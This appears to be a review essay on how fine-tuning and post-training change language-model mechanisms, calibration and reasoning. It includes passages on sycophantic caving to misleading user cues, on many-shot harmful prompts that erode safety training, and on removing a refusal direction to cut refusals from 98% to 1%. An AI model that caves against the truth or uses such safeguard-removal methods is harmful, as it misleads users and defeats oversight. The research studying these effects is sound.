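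The researchers searched for neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task, counting a's. In models that had rarely counted b's during pretraining and were fine-tuned at the smaller learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore this ability, but it lowered accuracy on the new task. Linear probes trained separately on the output of each block could still recover the number of a's from most of the tuned models. Probe accuracy dropped only in a model that had little pretraining on counting b's and was fine-tuned at the larger learning rate.

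In reverse fine-tuning, the third test, the researchers train the tuned model on the old task again and measure how fast it relearns it. After 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning, models that had often counted b in pretraining relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Models that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000. A comparison model that started out counting b and had to learn to count a needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the larger learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so for models that had rarely counted b, the pruning result is better evidence that the old ability survived.

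Attention maps from the compiled models are mostly consistent with this. After fine-tuning, the models usually still attended to *a*, even though the task was now to count *b*. Attention changed only when Jain and colleagues combined the larger learning rate with data that offered no shortcut. The conclusion that fine-tuning makes small, localised changes therefore depends on the learning rate and on whether an existing ability fits the new data.

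They repeated the tests on models trained to write short children's stories and then fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. Some of these models still put a twist in at least 44% of their stories, so fine-tuning had hardly removed the behaviour. One tuned model is a fairer test because it began at 12%, the same rate as a control pretrained without twists. After 30 iterations of training on twists, the tuned model used them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%. After 300 iterations the rates were 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 the control had caught up. The tuned model's weights had evidently kept something useful for writing twists, but fast relearning doesn't show that the model was still using it before this retraining.

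The recalibration test's result for the counting shortcut also depends on which recalibration functions are allowed. A wrapper that adds one to the old count changes every answer, but the new output depends only on the old one. If the test allowed any function of the class probabilities, recalibration could give five the probability that four had before, and the test would find no refinement gain. The usual version of the test adjusts only a temperature, which can't do this, so it would count the whole gain as refinement.

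### When old mechanisms stay in place

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same question in image classifiers. They define two models as mechanistically similar if changes to the same features of an image leave both models' performance unaffected. This is a claim about which features the models rely on, not about their internal steps. They related it to the path between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

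$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. A rise above that line is called a barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons, the two models must rely on different features. They allow that models relying on different features can sometimes be linearly connected.

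In one experiment, 60% of the training images had a small box added at a location that depended on the image's class. A network trained on these images learned to use the box. It was then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows accuracy in percent after ordinary fine-tuning and after a method that deliberately creates a barrier and discourages use of the box.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Barrier method |
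|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the location for the class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random location | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Original box, different image | 83.4 | 8.8 |

The two models are almost equally accurate on clean images, but the ordinarily tuned one still follows the box whenever there is one. The fine-tuning images had no boxes, so relying on the box did not raise the training loss, and there was little gradient pressure to remove that reliance. Testing the two models only on data like the fine-tuning data would not reveal the difference.

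There were two exceptions. Fine-tuning changed which features the model used when the learning rate was large. It also did so, even when it began at a small learning rate, if every pretraining image had a box that matched its class. In the second case, the pretrained network had learned to ignore the rest of the image, so it had nothing that could transfer to images without boxes, and fine-tuning had to build a new way to classify them.

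### New connections for arithmetic

Llama-7B already solved two thirds of the box prompts before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that findings from such tasks may not apply where the pretrained model does badly, which is where fine-tuning is most useful. They tested this with five kinds of arithmetic problem, mainly on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model that got 16% to 40% of them right before fine-tuning.

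Their method gives a score to each edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another. It compares the activations for a clean problem and a corrupted one, such as a sum with the plus sign changed to a minus:

$$\text{score}(E)=\left|(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}L\right|$$

The first factor is the difference in what the edge carries. The second is the average gradient of the loss at m = 5 points between the two activations. The product estimates how much patching the edge would change the loss, without a separate run for every edge. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and repeated the search at successive checkpoints during LoRA fine-tuning. They measured change as

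$$\Delta_S=\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\text{number that changed between checkpoints }t\text{ and }t+1}{\text{number in the first circuit}}$$

once for edges and once for nodes, the components that the edges connect. In the three tasks they show in detail, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing components, and they contrast this with the earlier finding that it adds a few components to a stable circuit.

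However, the comparison is biased towards showing more change in edges than in nodes. For example, a first circuit might have 10 nodes and 100 edges. If 20 edges drop out of the top 5%, 20 others replace them, and every node keeps at least one edge, the change is 40% for edges and zero for nodes. This can happen even if no connection changed much, because an edge that moves from just below the cut-off to just above it counts as new. An edge that enters and leaves repeatedly is counted every time.

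Wang and colleagues also measured how much circuits vary without fine-tuning, by altering the arithmetic problems and repeating the search. The pretrained circuit was much more stable than that of a randomly initialised network. But it still varied, and their change rate doesn't subtract that variation, so it overstates how much fine-tuning changed the circuit.

It's also unclear what a circuit represents when the model mostly fails. Before fine-tuning, the circuits reproduced roughly 80% or more of the full model's measured performance. But when the model solves only 18% of the problems, a faithful circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers, so it would hardly be surprising to find a different circuit for right answers.

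A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers whose edges had changed most and gave them a higher LoRA rank, which allows larger updates. As a control, they gave five random layers the same higher rank. The table shows accuracy in percent, with LoRA results averaged over five runs.

| Task | Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, random layers | LoRA, most-changed layers |
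|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 18.3 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

Adding capacity to the most-changed layers worked better than adding it to random layers on every task, by more than ten points on number sequences. The edge scores are therefore informative about where training helps. But most of the changes were in the middle of the network, so choosing five middle layers might have worked as well. Extra capacity in a layer may also help either by improving an existing computation or by allowing a new one to form.

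### New heads or a longer list

Prakash and colleagues also searched for a circuit in Goat from scratch and found one with 175 attention heads, compared with 72 in Llama's. This difference is their main evidence that fine-tuning adds heads to the circuit.

| Group | Llama circuit | Goat circuit | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
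| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" describes the Goat circuit as approximately a superset of the Llama circuit. The Goat circuit contains 54 of the Llama circuit's 72 entries (75%), and most of the missing ones are value fetchers.

Much of the circuit's growth may come from the search settings. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so the researchers decide how many to consider. They started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for Goat, then removed those that contributed little. The starting lists for structure readers had 5 heads for Llama and 40 for Goat. Because the Llama circuit could not have contained more than 5 structure readers, the increase to 39 in Goat doesn't show that fine-tuning recruited 34 new ones.

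Llama itself apparently used attention heads outside its 72-head circuit. With all the circuit's value fetchers switched off, the full Llama model still solved 19% of the prompts, while the rest of the circuit on its own solved none. Some of the heads outside the circuit may be backups.

Another result casts doubt on whether the additional heads were new. When Prakash and colleagues ran the Goat circuit in Llama, with Llama's own weights, accuracy rose from the full model's 0.66 to 0.77, which closed about two thirds of the gap with Goat without any training. They suggest that accuracy rose because the circuit leaves out heads in Llama that work against the right answer. Many of the Goat circuit's heads could therefore already contribute to the task in Llama, and fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing interference from other heads. A fairer comparison would search both models for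 circuits with the same starting numbers and the same required faithfulness.

The cut-off also affects how similar two circuits look. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division. The two shared 51 of their 100 highest-scoring edges but only 357 of their top 1,000, so the overlap fell from 51% to 36%. Any claim that a circuit kept half its edges after fine-tuning needs to be compared with the overlap between circuits for different tasks, which can be just as large.

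Whether a study finds a changed mechanism depends just as much on the unit it compares. Counting heads will miss a head that now reads from a different source, while counting edges will show a change when the same heads exchange slightly more or less information. Comparing functions, as Prakash and colleagues did with position, can find the same mechanism even when different heads carry it out. Testing whether an old explanation still holds therefore requires the unit that the explanation uses.

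### Old heads in a new format

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) followed one circuit through the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The study used multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. A switch occurs when a model answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it. In three of the five models where the study traced the heads, restoring eight attention heads to their activations without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of switches across four kinds of cue. Restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

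The prompt format affected whether fine-tuning appeared to make models cave, meaning give up a right answer. In four of six model families, post-trained models appeared to cave more than their pretrained versions when both received questions in a chat format. But most pretrained models can barely answer in that format, so they have few right answers to give up. With plain-text prompts, which both versions can handle, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four families.

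The heads seem to predate assistant training. Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained query and output weights for the relevant heads into an assistant model, and its caving hardly changed. If training had stored the behaviour in those weights, the caving should have dropped. However, the copied heads still receive their inputs from the assistant's other layers, so the test doesn't rule out a change elsewhere in the model.

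Training a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues, made it cave in chat format as much as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found earlier in Meta's assistant version of the model accounted for 54% to 73% of the resulting switches.

Some of the caving can be produced without fine-tuning. Eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained model's caving from 22% to 69% on items where an assistant caves. The same text without chat roles had no such effect in a larger test. This resembles Kotha and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning changes the task a model infers from its prompt. A few turns of conversation can apparently cause a similar shift without changing the weights.

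### Swapping attention between checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment on language models that, if run on TabPFN v2, would test the attention account of that model. They compared two successive checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and of OLMo-2-7B, open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The first checkpoint was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the second had additional reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

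The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, which also included larger versions of these models. This effect is a difference between probabilities, so output scaling could increase it, but there was no reliable change in confidence on the questions without cues.

They then replaced each checkpoint's attention weights in six middle layers with those the other checkpoint produced on the same prompt. Each checkpoint computed everything else, including the value vectors, with its own parameters. The cue's effect differs between the two checkpoints, and M is the fraction of that difference that the swap transfers. For example, if the cue raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in one checkpoint and 0.40 in the other, and the swap changes the first increase to 0.37, M is 0.7. With suggested answers as cues, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models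 and in both directions.

Attention in these layers is therefore sufficient for most of the difference, but the experiment did not meet Gupta and colleagues' requirement that the middle layers have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. In Tulu, some random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains the main head that writes the answer, had an M of 0.63 to 0.74. When they excluded that layer in a second round, none of the 20 random sets per model reached 0.3. The change probably begins in the middle layers and acts through a later head, though they added the second control after seeing the problem with the first.

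Swapping queries, keys and values separately gave less uniform results. In OLMo, the queries alone transferred 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference. In Tulu, all three had some effect, with M between 0.33 and 0.50. The two models may have reached similar behaviour through different changes.

Multiplying attention to the cue by a single factor worked about as well as the full swap. The researchers chose the factor so that certain later heads attended to the cued letter as often as in the other checkpoint. Applying it in the same middle layers gave an M of 0.75 to 0.99. Reinforcement learning may have mostly strengthened the cue's influence without changing how the model finds the cue. The factor applies only to the words of the cue, so it isn't an attention temperature. The evidence covers multiple-choice questions and one pair of checkpoints per model, and the same heads play only a modest role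 when models answer freely.

### Fine-tuning's share of one response

All of these experiments average over many prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running hidden state. For layer l of the tuned model, with hidden state x_l, they write

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+P_l+F_l,\qquad P_l=f_l^{\text{pre}}(x_l),\qquad F_l=f_l^{\text{tuned}}(x_l)-f_l^{\text{pre}}(x_l)$$

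P_l is what the pretrained layer would add at this point, and F_l is the difference that fine-tuning makes. Both start from the tuned model's hidden state, so the split is exact. The tuning contribution compares their totals at the last token of the prompt:

$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\lVert\sum_l F_l\rVert_1}{\lVert\sum_l P_l\rVert_1+\lVert\sum_l F_l\rVert_1}$$

The norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If this norm is 90 for the pretrained total and 10 for the fine-tuning total, TuCo is 0.1. The calculation requires both models but no labelled data.

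Nuti and colleagues checked that F_l affects behaviour by multiplying it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. Choosing the best factor for each MMLU subject significantly improved held-out accuracy on 71% of the subjects, so full-strength fine-tuning is evidently not best for every subject. Average gains ranged from 1.0% to 2.7%. TuCo was also higher on chat prompts than on web text, as expected for models tuned on chats. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89% of the time.

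TuCo can also change with the examples in a prompt. The contribution of fine-tuning fell in two Llama 2 models and in Gemma 7B as prompts included more harmful exchanges designed to make the model abandon its safety training. It rose in Llama 2 7B when the examples showed the assistant refusing. Whether it rises or falls seems to depend on whether the examples agree with what the model learned in fine-tuning, since a longer context alone doesn't reduce it.

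We can't tell from the size of this contribution whether fine-tuning changed a mechanism. If Goat's value fetchers kept their old weights and only received a clearer position signal, their better output would count towards P_l, because the pretrained layer would have produced it from the same input. And if fine-tuning moved a computation from layer 5 to layer 6, the differences in the two layers might cancel, even though different components would now perform it.

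TuCo can also fail to detect a change in confidence. Fine-tuning could halve every entry in the matrix that converts the final hidden state into output logits, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to 2. TuCo would be zero because that matrix lies outside the layers in the formula. If the layers produced the same change in confidence, TuCo would be positive, so two models with identical predictions could have different TuCo values.

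## Confidence and sharpening in post-trained language models

Post-training fine-tunes a pretrained language model, or base model, into an assistant or a reasoning model. It often makes the model overconfident, though in an early experiment a single output temperature corrected much of this. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by sharpening, which makes responses that were already likely under the base model even more likely. Their argument resembles the claim that fine-tuning mainly adjusts confidence, but sharpening whole responses can change which answer a model gives.

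### Calibration after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) briefly tests models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer. These models looked very miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on several independent tasks. On a question with two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), found that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

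Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, using the same plain prompt for both and also the chat format for the tuned versions.

| Model | Accuracy (%), base | Accuracy (%), tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Calibration error, tuned, chat format |
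|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Most of the damage appears even without the chat format, so it comes mainly from the changed weights. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 22,267 questions. When base and post-trained models received identical bare prompts, the post-trained models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many of the errors that the paper uses to measure overconfidence.

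Accuracy rose for every model in the table. A temperature can't change which answer ranks first, so post-training also reordered some answers. The Brier score got worse for every model, but refinement may still have improved, with worse calibration outweighing the gain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't fit a temperature, which would have shown how much of the worsening in Brier score it could reverse.

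Tuning sometimes seems to change confidence and little else. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that confidence rose without any gain in accuracy in languages absent from the tuning data. But other results suggest that a single temperature is too simple a correction. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), RLHF generally worsened both the calibration error and the AUC, a measure of ranking, of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities, so the confidence scores had probably also become less informative.

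Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that the shift after RLHF varies, and they predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal features. This improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier correction methods. The method never changes the top token, but it isn't output scaling as defined here, because it can separate answers that had the same original probability. For example, if a model gives two answers a probability of 0.95 each, temperatures of 1.5 and 3 turn these into 0.88 and 0.73. Under the recalibration test, any resulting gain would count as refinement.

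A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model whether it was correct. The average probability of "true" was 0.16 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. A temperature that corrects the model's confidence in one format would therefore be wrong for the other.

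### Neurons that control confidence

Some neurons in a model's last feed-forward layer, called entropy neurons, also adjust its confidence while hardly affecting how it ranks answers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they work.

After the last layer, a language model applies LayerNorm, which centres the hidden state and divides it by its standard deviation. The unembedding matrix W_U then converts the result into one logit per token. An entropy neuron adds a vector w to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation a. This vector points in a direction that W_U almost ignores, so it adds next to nothing to the logits directly. But it makes the hidden state longer, which increases the standard deviation s and shrinks everything else:

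$$\text{logits}=W_U\,\frac{h+a\,w}{s(h+a\,w)}\approx\frac{W_U\,h}{s(h+a\,w)}$$

Suppose h, the rest of the hidden state after centring, has length 3 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length is then 5, so all logits shrink to three fifths of their values without the neuron. A probability of 0.83 between two options falls to 0.72, as it would with an output temperature of 1.67.

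To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value, once letting LayerNorm's denominator change in response and once holding it constant. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had similar effects on the loss. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the denominator constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in four other model families, including Llama 2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, ablating them had no effect.

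Confidence and ranking aren't perfectly separate. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating entropy neurons made several models more likely to copy an answer from the prompt instead of using what they had learned in training. In Phi-1.5, the rate of switches between sources of knowledge, in any direction, was in the top 1% of the rates from ablating 100 random sets of neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons can change the ranking, and they work more like an output intercept than a temperature.

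Fine-tuning could therefore improve calibration by changing an internal mechanism in a way that has almost the same effect as output scaling. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the mechanism would change but only the model's confidence would be affected.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether entropy neurons explain the change in confidence after post-training. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the most uniform direct effect on the logits. In five comparisons, between eight and ten of these neurons were the same before and after post-training. For the shared neurons, a ratio that combines the size of a neuron's weights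 with the uniformity of its effect also hardly changed. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the comparison covered only weights. In the example above, post-training could change earlier layers so that the neuron stops firing on a certain kind of question. The probability would then rise from 0.72 back to 0.83, even though the neuron's output weights were the same. Post-training usually changes weights only slightly, so lists of neurons chosen by their weights before and after it would probably overlap heavily in any case.

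The influence of such neurons can change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ablating the three neurons in GPT-2 Medium had a smaller effect after ordinary fine-tuning than before it. Like TuCo, the method of Du and colleagues would miss a temperature built into the unembedding matrix, because their measure of uniformity divides by the size of the matrix's rows.

Researchers could test this better by running both models on the same text and recording how strongly the entropy neurons fire. They could then replace the post-trained model's activations for these neurons, or its LayerNorm denominator, with the base model's and measure how much of the difference in confidence disappears. If most of the difference remained, Du and colleagues' conclusion would be much more convincing.

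The confidence a model states in words may depend on other components. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that changing only ten components of instruction-tuned models greatly improved the calibration of their stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for confidence from the activations of base models. Adding it to the instruction-tuned versions still changed their stated confidence, so the signal survives post-training, though the tuned model may fail to express it. Raising the output temperature doesn't fix this kind of overconfidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models were still more likely to use confident wording than hedged wording at the highest temperature settings.

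Du and colleagues tested three other aspects of the models more directly, with differing results. For factual knowledge, they used activation patching on pairs of true and false statements about, for example, which country a city is in. The locations where patching changed the answer were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 between the Llama 3.1 base and instruct models. They set weak effects to zero before computing the correlations, which therefore mainly show that the strongest locations coincide. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Apparently, the post-trained model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones.

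They also calculated a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The base model's direction could flip the post-trained model's "true" and "false" answers about as well as the post-trained model's own direction could.

Refusal gave the opposite result. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations reduced the refusal rate to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Post-training can therefore preserve one internal representation and replace another in the same model, so a finding about truthfulness or confidence may not hold for the model's other behaviors.

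### Sharpening whole responses

The argument about sharpening concerns reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several responses to a problem and makes the better ones more probable. Trained models are much more likely than their base models to solve a problem in one attempt, but the base models often catch up when both get hundreds of attempts. Many researchers take this as evidence that training mainly concentrates probability on responses the base model could already produce.

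Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sharpening a base model without training it. They raised the probability of each whole response x to a power α greater than 1:

$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

This differs from lowering the token temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a response begins with opening A with probability 0.6 and opening B with probability 0.4. Opening A has three equally likely continuations, and opening B has one.

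| Response | Base model | Token probabilities squared | Whole-response probabilities squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, each of three continuations | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| B, only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All responses with opening A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Squaring the token probabilities favours A, the more likely opening, while squaring the whole-response probabilities favours B, which leads to the single most likely response. Karan and Du argue that squaring whole-response probabilities helps with reasoning, where a likely first step can lead to many continuations that are each unlikely.

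If the output is the whole response, this is output scaling with a temperature of 1/α, which never changes the ranking of responses but can change the ranking of final answers. Suppose all three responses with opening A reach the answer 12 and the response with opening B reaches 15. The base model gives 12 a probability of 0.6, while the squared distribution gives 15 a probability of 0.57. The ranking changes because we raise each response's probability to the power α before adding up the responses that share an answer. Attention temperature similarly applies before a model adds up the rows that share a label. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out this kind of sharpening.

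### Power sampling compared with training

Calculating the sum over all possible responses is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated revision. Their algorithm generates a block of tokens, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends mainly on the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions. It repeats this ten times per block, with α = 4. On mathematics problems, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

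They compared the results with those of models trained using GRPO on mathematics problems. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, HumanEval contains programming tasks and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one response.

| Model and test | Base | Low token temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
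| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

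On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 87% of the GRPO gain for both Qwen models. Lowering the token temperature alone achieved 67% of the gain for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one. Lowering the temperature can raise this kind of score because the model samples its response instead of always choosing the most likely token. The Phi results are weak evidence about training in general, since GRPO hardly improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

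Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with a realistic amount of computation, several power samplers don't come close to the power distribution and instead act as a search for likely responses. That search may be why power sampling works. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of these samplers solved 70.6% of MATH500, while a plain search that periodically kept only the most likely partial responses solved 70.0%.

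Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's MATH500 score to 78.4%, from 75.4% at a low token temperature. The training failed with the base model because shorter responses tend to have higher probability, so the model learned to give responses that were too short. Successful reinforcement learning therefore can't be equivalent to raising the base model's probabilities to a power. The weaker claim still holds, since the plain search also finds good answers using only the base model's probabilities.

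### Harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller benefits from power sampling. On MATH-500, it achieved only 18% to 27% of the training gain for three pairs of base and trained models. On 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it brought no consistent gain.

The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already included the gain from a lower temperature. If we use Karan and Du's low-temperature scores as the baseline for their MATH500 results, power sampling's share of the gain falls from about 87% to between 61% and 70%. That is still far more than 27%, so differences between the models or their training must also matter. The negative result on AIME is also limited, because the sampler produced more repetition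 and more responses without a final answer on these long responses, and its samples may have been far from the power distribution.

The difference between easy and hard problems also makes sense in theory. Suppose training maximises the average reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, with strength β. As Talwar and colleagues explain, the best solution is

$$p^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

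If the reward is the base model's log-probability, suitably scaled, the solution is exactly the power distribution, a result that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also derives. A reward that depends only on correctness raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, however unlikely the response was. Suppose only one of the three responses with opening A is correct. Squaring reduces its probability from 0.20 to 0.14, while a reward factor of 10 raises it to 0.71. Sharpening therefore helps when the base model's most likely response is usually right, but a correctness reward can also help when that response is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 71% of MATH-500 but only 10% of the AIME problems.

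To find out where the rest of the gain comes from, they let the base model write the responses and checked each token against the trained model. When the two models had different top choices, which happened at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token.

| Method, 120 AIME problems | Solved with one response (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
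| Same opening, base model's top token at the 4% of positions | 14.7 |
| Trained model's token at the 4% of positions | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

Using the trained model's tokens at these few positions produced 90.5% of the gain. Adjusting the token temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so it can't explain most of the improvement. Forcing the word "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced about a third of the gain alone. This part of the gain looks more like the result of prompting the base model to use an ability it already had. Later token choices mattered more, and simple rules didn't reproduce them. For example, forcing the word "Wait" after certain steps reduced the score to 4.5%.

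With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that the base model could already produce many of the correct answers. Some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses, though, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new reasoning, but they cite work on the other side of the debate. *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve, and Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

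The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in a trivial sense every solution is already in the base model. But if the base model would need a billion attempts to find a solution, it's hardly useful to call the trained model's success sharpening. This could happen when a solution combines two familiar skills that the base model often uses separately but very rarely uses together.

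### What a matching score would show

If sampling from the base model matched the trained model's score, we wouldn't need a new mechanism to explain that score, but training could still have produced one. Two methods can each solve 75% of a test but solve different problems, or solve the same problems by different steps. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uncertainty about the next token dropped below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while in a trained version it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. A changed representation could cause this difference without a new reasoning process, but the difference does show that models with equal scores can have different internal activity.

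Even perfect sharpening would require the model to compute something new. Talwar and colleagues write the power distribution for the next token t as

$$p_\alpha(t)\propto p(t)^\alpha\,\zeta(t)$$

where ζ(t) adds up the probabilities of all possible continuations after t, each raised to the power α. With α = 2, ζ is 1/3 for opening A and 1 for opening B. Multiplying these by the squared probabilities, 0.36 and 0.16, gives 0.12 and 0.16, and therefore the 0.43 for opening A in the earlier example.

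The base model's next-token probabilities don't include ζ, so power sampling compensates by generating and comparing many continuations. A trained model that produced the same distribution in one pass would have to estimate how each candidate token's possible continuations would turn out before choosing one. The network's computation would therefore have to change, even though its distribution over whole responses would only be a rescaled version of the base model's.
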